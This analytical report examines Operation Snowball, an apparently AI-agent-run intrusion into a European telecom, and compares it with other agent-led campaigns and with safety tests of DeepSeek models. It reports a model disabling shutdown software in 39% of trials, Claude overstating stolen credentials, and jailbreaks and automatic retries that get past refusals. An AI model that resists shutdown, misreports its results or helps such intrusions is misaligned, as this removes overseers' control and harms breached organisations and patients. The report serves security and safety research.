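Malbear had good evidence for some of its findings and much weaker evidence for others, a difference that headlines tend to omit. The table lists six of the main claims. The third column is partly inference because, although Infosecurity Magazine separates what the transcripts showed from what the agent reported, none of the press accounts reproduces the files.

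| Claim | Reported by | Record behind it | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack lasted more than two weeks | Infosecurity Magazine | Probably the dates of the transcripts | The provider's logs |
| The agent got in through BroadWorks | Infosecurity Magazine, The Hacker News | Probably command output, including stolen keys | A match between those keys and the provider's public certificates |
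| The agent breached all 13 hosted organisations | Știrile ProTV | None reported | Logs or statements from each organisation |
| The agent took thousands of billing rows | The Hacker News, Știrile ProTV | The agent's report that it reached them; the evidence of copying is unclear | The copied rows, or records of outgoing traffic |
| The agent reached millions of patient records | Infosecurity Magazine | The agent's report, with Malbear's description of the number | The database's login records and a row count |
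| The operator spoke Chinese | Infosecurity Magazine, Știrile ProTV | The operator's own messages | The operator's identity |

### Command output and the agent's summaries

The model chose each command but did not write the machine's reply. If the model was wrong about a machine, the reply could reveal the error to anyone reading the transcript later. Summaries lack this check because the model writes them from whatever is in its context, and a sentence about a successful break-in looks the same whether or not the break-in happened.

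Command output can still mislead. Agents often write and run small programs, and if one ends by printing "access confirmed", those words would appear in the transcript as output even though they were the model's claim. The machine could also be a decoy that defenders had filled with invented data. Models occasionally write out the result they expect from a command without running it, and an investigator can catch this only if the framework records real results separately.

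The agent awarded itself points for each break-in, which made overstatement more likely. It could count an ambiguous result, such as an unusual error from a login page, as a success without anyone checking. The operator might not have noticed the mistake until a later step depended on that result. In a 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic investigated, its model Claude overstated its results even without a points scheme, claiming to have stolen credentials that did not work.

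The whole folder could in principle be a forgery. Language models have made it easy to produce 70 plausible transcripts, but the motive is hard to see, and the forger would have had to wait for a stranger to find them.

Malbear could also check some of the contents from outside the provider's network, including the SSL material that the agent took from the telephone platform. A website sends its SSL certificate to every visitor, and the certificate contains a public key that matches only one private key. If the stolen material includes a private key, Malbear could compare it with the provider's certificate. A match would nearly prove that the attacker had files from the provider's machines. The press accounts mention no such check.

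### The length of the attack and the way in

The length of the attack is one of the more reliable claims, because computers date files automatically and the agent had little reason to change the dates. But the dates measure how long the agent worked, which may be longer than it was inside the network, since it could have spent the first few days scanning from outside. According to Amar Ujala's headline, the agent was inside the telecom for two weeks, while Infosecurity Magazine reports only that it spent more than two weeks attacking. The attack could also have lasted longer than the files indicate if the operator deleted or moved some of the transcripts.

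There is fairly good evidence that the agent exploited BroadWorks. Malbear gives the exact release of the software and describes specific files the agent recovered from it, and a model is less likely to make up a working key than to falsely claim it found one. It is less certain that BroadWorks was the first way in. Malbear could establish the order of events only from the sessions it had, and the operator may have explored the network by hand before the agent started.

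### How many organisations the agent breached

Știrile ProTV counts all 13 hosted organisations as compromised, but its own headline calls them targets, and Malbear's post leaves the number open.

"Targeted" can mean that the agent put an organisation's address on a list, scanned its servers, logged in to one of them, or found its data on a machine belonging to the provider. Logging in is a breach, unlike scanning. Reading an organisation's data on someone else's machine is also a breach, though the organisation's own security staff might see no trace of it.

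The evidence is strongest for the provider itself. It is next strongest for the healthcare organisation, because Infosecurity Magazine cites the transcripts, rather than the agent's reports, for the theft of that organisation's Active Directory data. The agent therefore probably held data from at least two organisations. The press accounts contain no evidence about any other individual hosted organisation.

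The true number could also be higher than 14. If the agent opened the monitoring backups mentioned in its reports, it may have obtained information about customers that were never on its target list. The provider is best placed to count them, because a hosted customer can usually examine its own server but not the host's network or backups.

### The billing records

The Hacker News reports, citing Malbear, that the agent exfiltrated thousands of rows of billing and device records. Știrile ProTV also reports that the agent extracted them. Infosecurity Magazine reports only that the agent claimed to have reached the billing records. It adds that Malbear's post does not distinguish data that was taken from data that was only staged, meaning gathered in one place, often inside the victim's network, ready to be copied out.

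The difference between reading billing rows and copying them out of the network may be smaller than it looks. The framework had to fetch each row from the provider's network and put it into the model's context before the model could read it. The transcripts of those exchanges ended up on the attacker's server, so any row that appears in a transcript had left the network, whatever the agent intended to do with the rest.

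An agent could also copy thousands of rows just by reading them into its context. If a row takes up about 50 tokens, a context of one million tokens holds at most 20,000 rows. Millions of rows would not fit, so the agent would have had to save them to a file and move the file.

The attacker may not be the only outsider with the subscribers' data. If the operator paid a company to run DeepSeek Flash, the rows passed through that company's computers. Anyone who found the open folder before Pham did could also have downloaded whatever it held.

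Știrile ProTV's subheading describes the records as thousands of telecom bills. But one subscriber could account for several bills and several devices, so there could be far fewer people than rows in the data.

### The patient records

The accounts mostly describe access to the patient records, not copying. Laurente-Ticong's summary says the agent accessed a database that held millions of them, although the article's illustration includes a data stream labelled as health record extraction. Știrile ProTV distinguishes the two, reporting that the agent extracted billing data but gained access to medical files.

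It is less clear what the "millions" are. Știrile ProTV's phrase, "medical files", suggests one for each person. Amar Ujala's summary refers to lakhs of patients (a lakh is 100,000), but the article itself refers to lakhs of records in the patient, vaccination and appointment tables. The plural "lakhs" is often a loose way of saying "a great many", so it isn't good evidence of a lower figure. But counting patients and counting rows can give very different results. For example, a hospital group with 300,000 patients, each with four vaccinations and three appointments, would have:

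300,000 + (300,000 × 4) + (300,000 × 3) = 2.4 million rows

The "millions of patient records" could belong to 300,000 people. If "millions" refers only to the patient table, the hospital system would have to cover a large region or a small country.

A database can return the number of rows in a table without displaying any of them, so the number of patient records is reliable if the transcripts include that output, even if the agent never opened a record. If the number appears only in the agent's summary, it could be a guess. Infosecurity Magazine attributes the claim of access to the agent but the description "millions of patient records" to Malbear, so Malbear may have seen a count.

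Oracle is not the usual database for TrakCare, which raises a further doubt. The database may have been a secondary copy, or the agent may have misidentified the software, for instance by mistaking a separate database that exchanged data with TrakCare for TrakCare itself. The patients could still be real even if the agent named the wrong software.

The system could also have been a test copy, which would fit the default password. Hospitals and their suppliers set up such copies to train staff and try out upgrades, and tend to secure them less carefully. Some contain a full copy of the real data, but others contain only invented patients, which would make the breach much less serious. A few sample rows in a transcript might not be enough to tell which kind this was, but the hospital could easily check.

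The database was small enough to copy easily. At 500 bytes a row, its 2.4 million rows would come to 1.2 gigabytes, which an ordinary business connection could send in a few minutes. None of the accounts mentions a copy in the open folder. This is weak evidence that the agent did not copy the database, because the operator could have stored the copy elsewhere.

### What CISA's listing adds

CISA's listing of the BroadWorks flaw may be based on Malbear's post, so it may not be independent confirmation that attackers had used the flaw. CISA gave its standard reason for the listing, evidence of active exploitation. CISA (2025) also added five flaws in unrelated products to the catalogue "based on evidence of active exploitation", without describing the evidence for any of them.

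The flaw's entry in the public register offers a better clue. CISA adds notes to these entries, and the change history on OpenCVE, a site that tracks the register, shows that the exploitation status changed from "none" to "active". CISA dated its new assessment 10 November, the day it listed the flaw. CISA's notes in MITRE's entry link to its own catalogue and to Malbear's post about Snowball.

This suggests that CISA relied on the post, but doesn't prove it. CISA might have had a confidential report from the provider, or from a different victim, and linked to the post because it was public. Malbear might also have given CISA the transcripts. In that case the listing would reflect a second opinion on the same evidence.

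Cisco does not provide separate confirmation either. When it released the fix on 19 August, it knew of no malicious use of the flaw. On 13 November it updated its part of the register entry to note that the flaw had joined CISA's catalogue, but it mentioned no attack that Cisco itself had seen. The apparent agreement among Malbear, CISA and Cisco may therefore depend on one folder of files.

There was clearer evidence of attacks on the Openwave flaw that CISA listed on the same day. The Hacker News reports that a Japanese vulnerability portal had already published a warning in which the software's developer said attacks had been observed. The BroadWorks entry includes no comparable statement from Cisco.

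### Why victims may stay silent

European law may not have forced the victims to identify themselves publicly, because most of the reports it requires go to authorities, who need not publish them.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to the patient and billing records. An organisation that controls personal data must report a breach to its data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must usually tell the people affected as well. Unauthorised access counts as a breach, so showing that nobody had copied its records would not by itself exempt a hospital from reporting.

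The hospital, not the telecom, would normally have to notify the patients. A company that only hosts a customer's data must alert the customer, who then deals with the authority and the public. The telecom would be directly responsible for its own subscribers' billing records.

NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, covers telecoms, data centres and many healthcare providers. After a significant incident, an organisation must send its national authority or incident-response team an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. Authorities can inform the public if that would help contain the incident or otherwise serve the public interest.

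If the provider first learned of the intrusion from Malbear's post on 8 November, its early warning would have been due on 9 November, its fuller notification on 11 November, and its final report around 11 December. It could have met the first two deadlines without making any public statement.

The provider may also have learned of the breach much later, and under both laws the reporting deadline runs from when the organisation becomes aware of it. If nobody contacted the provider, it would have had to recognise itself from an anonymous description. A "European" telecom could also be outside the EU, in a country with its own rules.

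The number of people affected by a breach can take a long time to emerge, even after the organisation discloses it. Oracle told some customers in March 2025 that intruders had got into its healthcare unit's servers. The total of nearly 20 million people became public only in 2026, when the Texas attorney general released it, according to NDTV Profit's *Oracle Healthcare Breach Exposes Personal Data Of Nearly 20 Million People*. American law is different, but counting patients across many hospitals is slow anywhere.

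A few weeks of silence are therefore weak evidence against Malbear's account. A year of silence would be stronger evidence, because a hospital that had exposed millions of people's records would probably have to write to them, and a newspaper would be likely to hear about that many letters.

### Who the operator was

The evidence that the operator wrote in Chinese is strong. The operator's messages are in the transcripts, and someone who did not expect strangers to read them had little reason to fake the language. The agent's Chinese replies add almost no evidence, because a model usually answers in the user's language.

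Malbear went slightly further and assessed the activity as consistent with a Chinese-origin operator. That is plausible, but many people outside China write Chinese, and messages such as "Go on" provide very little evidence about their author. The longer messages may provide more, because writers in mainland China and Singapore generally use simplified characters, those in Taiwan and Hong Kong generally use traditional ones, and vocabulary varies by region. The jailbreak drew on a public template, so it is a poor sample of the operator's own writing.

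The times of the messages over the two weeks might also indicate when the operator slept, and so suggest a time zone. But China shares its time zone with Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia, so even a clear pattern would not identify the country.

In the other DeepSeek case, Unit 42 had two online aliases, the person's activity on the code-hosting site GitHub and a location in Zhuhai, China, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*. The accounts of Operation Snowball contain no alias, personal account or city, and they don't establish that all the messages came from one person.

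Malbear did not link the operator to a state, and the choice of DeepSeek is no reason to do so, because anyone can download its open-weight models. TeamT5 told The Straits Times that it had obtained scripts and logs showing hackers affiliated with the Chinese government using DeepSeek throughout their operations, but the individual in Zhuhai used it too.

The target and the operator's conduct are mixed evidence about who was behind the intrusion. Telecom subscriber records are useful to intelligence services, which makes a state link more plausible, but criminals can also sell or exploit them. Leaving the working folder open looks amateurish, but professionals make the same mistake. The Straits Times, for example, describes a public shared drive with thousands of Chinese-language screenshots of work at a start-up of about ten people. Researchers used the drive to discover that a company selling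 hacking software had used ChatGPT during an attack.

To link Snowball to a known group, investigators would need more distinctive evidence, such as a server, custom code or an online account that the group had used before. Malbear has the address of the attacker's server and the contents of the folder. If Malbear shares them, other security firms could compare them with their own records.

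## How it compares with other intrusions run by AI agents

By the end of November 2026, security companies had documented more than a dozen intrusions in which AI agents did much of the work. Six are the most useful comparisons with Snowball because investigators described the operator's role, the targets and the results in some detail. In five of the six, as in Snowball, most of the evidence came from a server left exposed.

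### How much the humans did

In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and had got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign, such as whether to move from scouting a target to attacking it.

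Snowball's operator probably sent more messages than that, at least 70 if each of the 70-odd sessions began with one. But Anthropic counted decisions, and a message such as "Go on" is hardly a decision. Choosing the subnet and putting three hosts off limits are closer to decisions of that kind.

Claude claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its findings, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic ran the model and could see the requests, so its evidence on this point is good.

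Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* reports a similar-looking figure for a much smaller operation. It analyses more than 200 sessions from March and April 2026 in which a Russian-speaking criminal used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to run a botnet (a group of infected computers under one person's control). The AI wrote 89% of the text in the logs and the operator wrote 11%. The botnet included eight computers in a dental clinic, through which the operator could access the clinic's patient database.

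That 89% is less impressive than it sounds, because language models are wordy. A ten-word order and an 80-word reply produce the same split. Trend Micro also estimates that the AI did all the coding, ran all the commands and did 90% of the debugging, which is closer to what Anthropic measured. For Snowball, the split would depend mainly on whether the count included the 78,000-character prompt, which is probably longer than everything else the operator wrote.

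In the dental-clinic logs, the agent also had a new server running long before the botnet worked on it. The operator told the agent to move the botnet at 12:42, and the server was running at 12:48, which explains the six minutes in the title. But when the operator came back from a break at 14:20, no infected computers had connected. The agent found the cause at 15:12 and told the operator to shut down the old server, and the computers were back at 15:22. The whole move took two hours and 40 minutes, and the agent spent part of that time waiting for a person. Snowball's agent may also have waited between messages.

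Those computers were already infected before the move, so this part of the case is evidence about running a botnet rather than breaking into a network. In an earlier report on the same person, Trend Micro counted 29 cracked WordPress administrator accounts, one infiltrated company and one emptied cryptocurrency wallet. It concluded that AI had increased the scale of the operation but had not guaranteed large-scale success.

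The human was busier in BOSSAI, a campaign that the security company Acronis investigated. Acronis (2026) describes a single operator who used agents to scout, attack and manage infrastructure. According to Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks*, the operator, whom Acronis believes to be Taiwanese, targeted hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Some of the 12 agents wrote code, while others scanned websites or carried out attacks. They did not communicate with one another, so the operator had to coordinate their work.

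According to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026), BOSSAI's operator assigned tasks through the messaging apps WeChat and LINE. Several of the agents' tools ran without asking for approval, so the agents could take many steps without permission even though a person was constantly assigning them work. Counting approvals would therefore make the operator seem far less involved than counting assignments would.

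Some of BOSSAI's results were serious. Cybernews reports that a patient-care platform belonging to Taipei's fire department exposed heart readings and ambulance video, and that the agents collected about 206,800 residential phone records in Mexico. In Thailand they identified 489 targets at 45 universities but took data from only three of the universities.

Hunt.io's *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek to Target Government* (2026) describes another intrusion, in which Claude Code ran the commands and kept track of sessions while a DeepSeek model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, did the reasoning. The software's name could therefore mislead a reader about which model was responsible. Hunt.io, which tracks attackers' servers, found the logs in an open directory in June 2026. The attackers had scanned more than 5,890 government machines in 10 countries and broken into government systems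 in Afghanistan and Thailand, as well as two Taiwanese companies. Hunt.io suspected from inconsistent file names that several people were working independently, so it is hard to tell how much any one of them did.

### What the agents achieved alone

DeepSeek's models have a mixed record in these cases. The agent in Unit 42's July 2026 report also used a DeepSeek model, which it ran through an open-source agent framework called Hermes. Its operator gave it orders over the messaging app Telegram. Between them, the operator and the agent tried to exploit more than 460 targets. The agent attacked some of these on its own and did not break into any of them.

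The agent came closer on its second attempt. After giving up on one product, it chose n8n, a program for automating office tasks, and found 25,209 copies exposed in China. It sampled about 100 of them, checked roughly 40 and found three running versions with a known flaw. But the attack required a web form that anyone could fill in without logging in, and none of the three had one. The agent scanned more than 50 other targets and had the same problem.

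Meanwhile the operator, working by hand, stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 servers. There may have been other victims, because the operator deleted a list of machines used in a bulk attack.

Unit 42 argues that the agent failed by a narrow margin, since weaker settings on the targets would have let it in. This is only partly convincing. The agent identified a serious flaw and the versions that had it, but much of a hacker's job is finding targets where an attack will work. According to the session log, the agent had already picked its targets when it reread the attack code and realised that the open form was important.

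The Snowball agent's task was easier in one respect. An agent that searches the whole internet for one flaw needs to find a machine with that flaw and the right settings. An agent inside a large company can use any weakness it finds, and internal systems, such as the hospital database with a default password, are often poorly protected because their owners assume that strangers can't reach them. Snowball's better results therefore don't establish that its model or framework was better than the one Unit 42 studied.

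Amazon's security researchers reported the clearest example of an agent doing something technically new. The operator gave the agents a list of addresses at East Asian universities and the goal "obtain shell access", which means gaining the ability to run commands on a machine (Help Net Security, *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks*, 2026). The agents ran on Cairn, a free framework that coordinates AI agents to find a path to a goal. The coverage does not name the model the agents used.

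One target was running MONAI Label, an application researchers use to label medical images. After they began mapping the application's interface, the agents took about 11 minutes to find a flaw with no public record and use it to write files to the server. They did not take full control of a university server until a later session, when they used the same flaw again. Infobae reports that MONAI Label requires no login by default, so anyone who could connect to it could use the flaw.

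The same agents failed at two universities. At one, they spent about 16 hours and 148 actions on a database without gaining control of it. That is slow for a machine, at about one action every six and a half minutes, though Mynavi News' *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026) describes each action as a series of operations. At the other, they gathered about 80 real usernames from public pages and tried more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords, or about 375 for each name, over more than six hours, but none worked.

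A person might have given up on the database after an hour or two. An agent costs little to leave running, so many failed attempts are acceptable if one eventually succeeds. The 11 minutes is a poor guide to how quickly such agents usually get in, because it is the time for one success in a campaign that lasted about 48 hours. The operator needed only a list of addresses to start the campaign.

The operator stepped in once, giving the agents a connection into a second university's network, which had the same vulnerable software, and telling them to attack other machines there. Amazon thinks the attacker used the new flaw to get that connection, but Infobae notes that Amazon did not confirm this second breach or report any theft of patient images or data.

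Outside evidence supports at least the claim that the flaw exists. The project's maintainers published a security notice on 18 November and, according to Mynavi News, a corrected version on 22 November, about ten weeks after the attack. CISA listed the flaw as exploited the next day, three days after Amazon's post, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026). Because it followed Amazon's post, this listing, like the BroadWorks one, may not be independent evidence of an attack.

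### The cases side by side

The table summarizes Snowball and the six other cases. The results it lists vary in reliability because investigators confirmed some breaches and inferred others from the attackers' files.

| Case | Model | The human's part | Targets | What succeeded | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowball | DeepSeek Flash | Set goals and limits, then sent mostly short messages | A telecom and 13 hosted organisations | Control of two servers and theft of credentials; access to patient records only by the agent's account | Malbear found an open directory |
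| 2025 espionage campaign | Claude | Made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign | About 30 organisations | A small number of breaches | Anthropic detected it on its own service |
| DeepSeek in Hermes | A DeepSeek model | Gave the agent tasks and ran separate attacks by hand | More than 460, by both methods | Nothing by the agent alone; by hand, data from three organisations and commands on 11 servers | The agent exposed the operator's files |
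| Cairn at universities | Not named | Supplied addresses and a goal, then stepped in for one session | Universities in East Asia | Full control of one server; probably a second breach | Amazon found a Cairn server with no password |
| Dental-clinic botnet | Gemini | Wrote 11% of the text and chose the tasks | A clinic, WordPress sites and others | Control of eight clinic computers; 29 cracked website accounts | The operator's working files were exposed |
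| BOSSAI | More than 10 models | Assigned and coordinated the work of 12 agents | Hundreds of organisations in 11 countries | Breaches at universities and emergency services | Acronis found a misconfigured server |
| Claude Code with DeepSeek | DeepSeek-v4-pro | Not clear, perhaps several people | More than 5,890 government machines scanned | Government systems in two countries and two Taiwanese companies | Hunt.io found an open directory |

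### What is unusual about Snowball

Snowball's agent apparently spent more than two weeks on one provider and the organisations hosted there, much longer than the two days of the Cairn campaign. The logs of two other campaigns cover longer periods, but their operators spread their effort over many victims or spent much of their time on other work. The dental-clinic logs cover about a month. Another gang, Aur0ra, used the coding assistant Cursor against at least seven companies, and its logs run from 8 April to 21 May, according to ČT24's *Ruští vyděrači obelhali agenta AI. Ten pro ně napadl několik firem*.

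Snowball's agent also got unusually deep into the network. Most of the agents in the table broke into separate systems, often internet-facing ones. Snowball's went on from its footholds to internal systems and, by its own account, a customer's hospital database. To do this, an agent has to work out what each new machine can reach, not just repeat one attack on many targets.

However, an earlier attack in Taiwan probably went further. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes an operation that spread to the country's nuclear safety agency, seven energy companies and a government email system. The attackers' framework combined Hermes with OpenClaw, another open-source agent project. On 13 August 2026, Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack, while Snowball has no such official confirmation.

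The operator's short messages are less distinctive than early coverage of Snowball suggested. The Cairn agents needed only a goal and a list of addresses for most of their campaign, and Aur0ra's hackers also gave their agent brief orders. BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* describes a novice in Ethiopia whose instructions were as vague as "recon this" (scout this target). It seems rare for an agent to keep making progress inside one network for two weeks with so little direction, though this judgement depends partly on how much progress the agent really made.

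Snowball also stands out for its lack of refusals. Gemini complied with most of the dental-clinic operator's requests, but refused to build a program that would spread itself across a network, and the operator moved on to other tasks. In some other sessions where safeguards stopped the model, it suggested how the operator could get around the obstacle by hand, so counting refusals alone would make the model look safer than it was.

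BOSSAI's operator had more trouble getting models to comply than Snowball's did. Cybernews reports that commercial models helped build the infrastructure but repeatedly refused to find or exploit vulnerabilities, and that Chinese models also refused and lectured the operator on cyber law. The operator had to fall back on weaker open-weight models, run on rented hardware, that made many mistakes. Snowball's operator apparently had a model that was both compliant and reasonably capable, though attackers also choose DeepSeek for its low cost.

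The length of Snowball's jailbreak is unusual too, but it may not explain much. The dental-clinic operator kept the jailbreak, the instructions for running the botnet and the guide to moving it in three text files totaling about five kilobytes, or at most about 5,000 characters. Snowball's prompt was more than 15 times as long. The two operators used different models for different work, so the comparison doesn't show that a short prompt would have been enough for Snowball.

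Most of the techniques in Snowball were ordinary. Help Net Security reports that earlier in November, Unit 42 described a suspected Chinese group that ran 25 Cairn operations and broke into 10 of its targets. The group relied mostly on weak credentials, ways around login checks and old flaws, and Snowball's agent used much the same methods. The MONAI Label case is much better evidence that agents can discover new flaws.

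BOSSAI and the dental-clinic operator also accessed patient information, so medical data doesn't set Snowball apart. At least one other campaign had a wider reach. In September, an attacker using Cairn and two other frameworks compromised at least 27 online retailers and stole more than 600,000 payment-card records, according to the security company Gambit. El Balad's *مخترق صيني يستخدم وكلاء الذكاء الاصطناعي لاختراق أكثر من 100 شركة* puts the cost of that campaign at about $8,000, or roughly $300 per retailer.

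Snowball has less outside confirmation than the intrusions reported by Hunt.io and Gambit. Hunt.io notified the affected organisations and national response teams a week before it published. After Gambit reported on Aur0ra, Reuters independently examined some of the stolen data and identified six of the victims, according to ČT24. Nobody has reported taking either step for Snowball. A journalist with access to the folder might be able to identify the telecom in the same way.

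### Why these cases cannot give a success rate

Researchers can usually read an operator's messages only if the operator makes a mistake. In the Snowball, Cairn, BOSSAI and Hunt.io cases, investigators found servers that anyone could access. CloudSEK, a security company, likewise based its account of an agent-run campaign against cryptocurrency firms on files in the operator's working directory. Operators who protected their servers with a password would probably not have appeared in these reports.

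This is a selection effect: the way researchers find cases influences what the cases look like. Careless operators are over-represented, and they may differ from careful ones in skill, choice of target and success. Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose there are 1,000 intrusions by agents, and careful operators are both better at hiding and better at breaking in:

| | Careful operators | Careless operators | All |
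|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusions | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Chance that researchers find the files | 2% | 20% | |
| Intrusions that researchers find | 18 | 20 | 38 |
| Share that succeed | 50% | 10% | 46% |
| Successes among those found | 9 | 2 | 11 |

Careless operators carry out 10% of the intrusions but account for 53% of those that researchers find. The apparent success rate is 11 out of 38, or 29%, but the true rate is 46%. Reading more transcripts would not correct this error, because they would come from the same skewed group.

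The known cases could instead make agents look more capable than they are, if researchers publish successes more readily than failures. A company that finds a folder full of failed attacks may not think it worth a report, while a case involving millions of patient records is likely to attract press coverage. Nobody knows which of these effects is larger.

Selection may even help explain why Snowball lasted so long. Suppose researchers have a 5% chance of finding an exposed server on any given day. They would find a server that was open for two days about 10% of the time, and one open for 14 days about 51% of the time. Long campaigns would then be over-represented among known cases even if most agent-run intrusions ended within days. The calculation assumes that operators take their servers down when they finish, but careless ones may not.

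Agents also directly affect which intrusions become known and how much researchers learn about them. The agent that Unit 42 studied exposed its operator, who was otherwise fairly careful and deleted attack files after use. Transcripts leaked from an agent-run operation give researchers a detailed account, while a leak from a manual operation may contain little more than tools and a list of commands.

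Published success rates are hard to combine because they count different things. The security company NorForge found more than 20 exposed Cairn control panels. In the largest group of attacks, roughly one task in ten reached its goal, and the successful ones took just under 23 hours on average, Help Net Security reports. Unit 42 counted 10 breaches in 25 Cairn operations, a rate of 40%. But an operation may contain many tasks, so the same campaign could have a low success rate per task and a high one per operation. The published accounts of Snowball give neither the number of tasks nor a confirmed number of breaches.

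A company that runs a model on its own computers can look for misuse among all its customers, including those who never leave a server open, but it cannot see what somebody does with a downloaded DeepSeek model. Anthropic, for example, scores accounts by the threat they pose, how much the model contributed and the harm involved. Before Unit 42 shared its findings on its July case, OpenAI had already flagged and disabled an account that it believes was linked to the operator.

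Victims' networks can provide evidence wherever the model runs, but the evidence is less direct. In ITPro's *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities*, the security company Bitdefender infers from the timing and style of the commands that an agent helped attack British schools. The attacker repeated a failed command after 41 seconds, changed one part of it 49 seconds later, and switched to a different tool 47 seconds after that. Snowball's agent responded to blocked attacks in a similar way. Bitdefender could not read the operator's instructions, though, so it could only infer that a person had chosen the objectives. TeamT5 told The Straits Times that it could not always identify which model an attacker had used.

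Many victims may not notice an intrusion by an AI agent. Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three real companies during badly configured tests, with no criminal involved, and that two of the companies had not detected the activity before Anthropic told them.

Decoy machines avoid some of these problems because they record even careful attackers. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* describes an Amazon decoy on which an attacker carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. Amazon had only moderate confidence that the attacker was an autonomous agent. CJ Moses, a security chief at Amazon, writes that in October and early November its decoys also captured requests containing agents' working memory. These requests reveal more than ordinary network traffic,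 but a decoy has no real patients or customers, and an attacker who realises it is a decoy may leave.

Decoys could eventually help researchers estimate how common agent-run attacks are, if the decoys can reliably distinguish agents from scripts. They would be less useful for estimating how often a campaign like Snowball succeeds. That would require a sample of intrusions chosen regardless of whether the operator made a mistake, such as all breaches reported to one national authority over a year, with enough evidence from each to determine whether an agent took part.

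## What tests show about DeepSeek's refusals and agents' hacking ability

Nobody has published a rerun of Snowball's tasks with and without the jailbreak, but FAR.AI, an AI safety group, made a similar comparison on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a larger relative of the Flash models. Its researchers asked the model for help with cyberattacks, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, first directly and then with jailbreaks. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every direct request but, with the jailbreaks, complied 98 to 100% of the time in every field.

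The three jailbreaks took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of work. The quickest had been posted on social media for an older model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and worked without changes. Snowball's operator also borrowed from a public template. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in coding, biology and chemistry, so a jailbreak need not make an agent noticeably worse at its job.

This is good evidence that V4-Pro's refusals depend on how a request is worded. It doesn't show that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak than competitors' models, because the team didn't test any of those. The researchers don't say how many requests they used, and they tested requests for harmful help, not an agent carrying out a long intrusion.

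In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, a different body from CISA) tried public jailbreaks on three DeepSeek models and several American ones. The DeepSeek models complied in 95 to 100% of tests and the American models in 5 to 12%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. DeepSeek has since replaced those models, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

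A more recent comparison suggests that DeepSeek's weak refusals are not simply a result of publishing the weights. Ubicloud, a cloud company, ran five common safety tests on several models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro averaged 78.9 out of 100, while Nemotron 3 Ultra, another open-weight model, averaged 93.6. The tests cover many kinds of harm, so they are only a rough guide to how the models respond to hacking requests.

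### Requests that do not look malicious

Models refuse far less often when a hacking request has no obviously criminal purpose. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model from another Chinese company. CAISI wrote 30 requests for hacking help, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, then repeated them with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both with and without the jailbreak, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

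CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks in which it had to build a working attack from a known software flaw. The model had up to 300 messages for each task and never refused. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested, which included DeepSeek V4. DeepSeek's model is therefore unlikely to have been much stricter than GLM-5.2.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested V4-Pro on hacking tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the model occasionally refused, mostly on reverse-engineering tasks, which involve working out what a program does without its source code. The testers got past these refusals by asking again a few times.

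Intermittent refusals barely slow an agent down. If a model refuses a request 20% of the time at random, it will refuse three times in a row only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). A framework could retry automatically and save only the useful reply. That could explain why Malbear found no refusals in the Snowball transcripts, though nobody has reported that the framework did this.

Long conversations create another weakness. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), which covers a set of open-weight models that researchers trained further for hacking, includes a test with 500 harmful requests. Attackers either sent a single message or kept adapting their messages to the model's answers. Single messages succeeded 10% and 12% of the time against two of the models, up from 8.2% before the extra training. Adaptive conversations succeeded between 86.8% and 96.4% of the time against the three models.

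An agent's session is also a long conversation, so tests that use single messages can make a model look much safer than it would be in an intrusion. But nobody has reported that Snowball's operator had to persuade the model to comply. If it complied mainly because the work looked routine, the operator might have done nearly as well with a short message claiming that the telecom had authorised a security test.

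### Tests of a Flash model

Snowball's operator did not use V4-Pro. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September 2026 and an update, V4.1-Flash-1017, on 17 October, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance*. If the intrusion began between 19 August and 25 October, the operator could have used either of these or the earlier V4 Flash.

Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, ran 34 evaluations of the October model, mainly to test whether an agent would exceed its instructions or escape human oversight rather than whether an outsider could jailbreak it. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model did better than earlier V4 models in several tests. When warned of an imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software 39% of the time, but 2% of the time when Fangcun explicitly told it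 to allow the shutdown.

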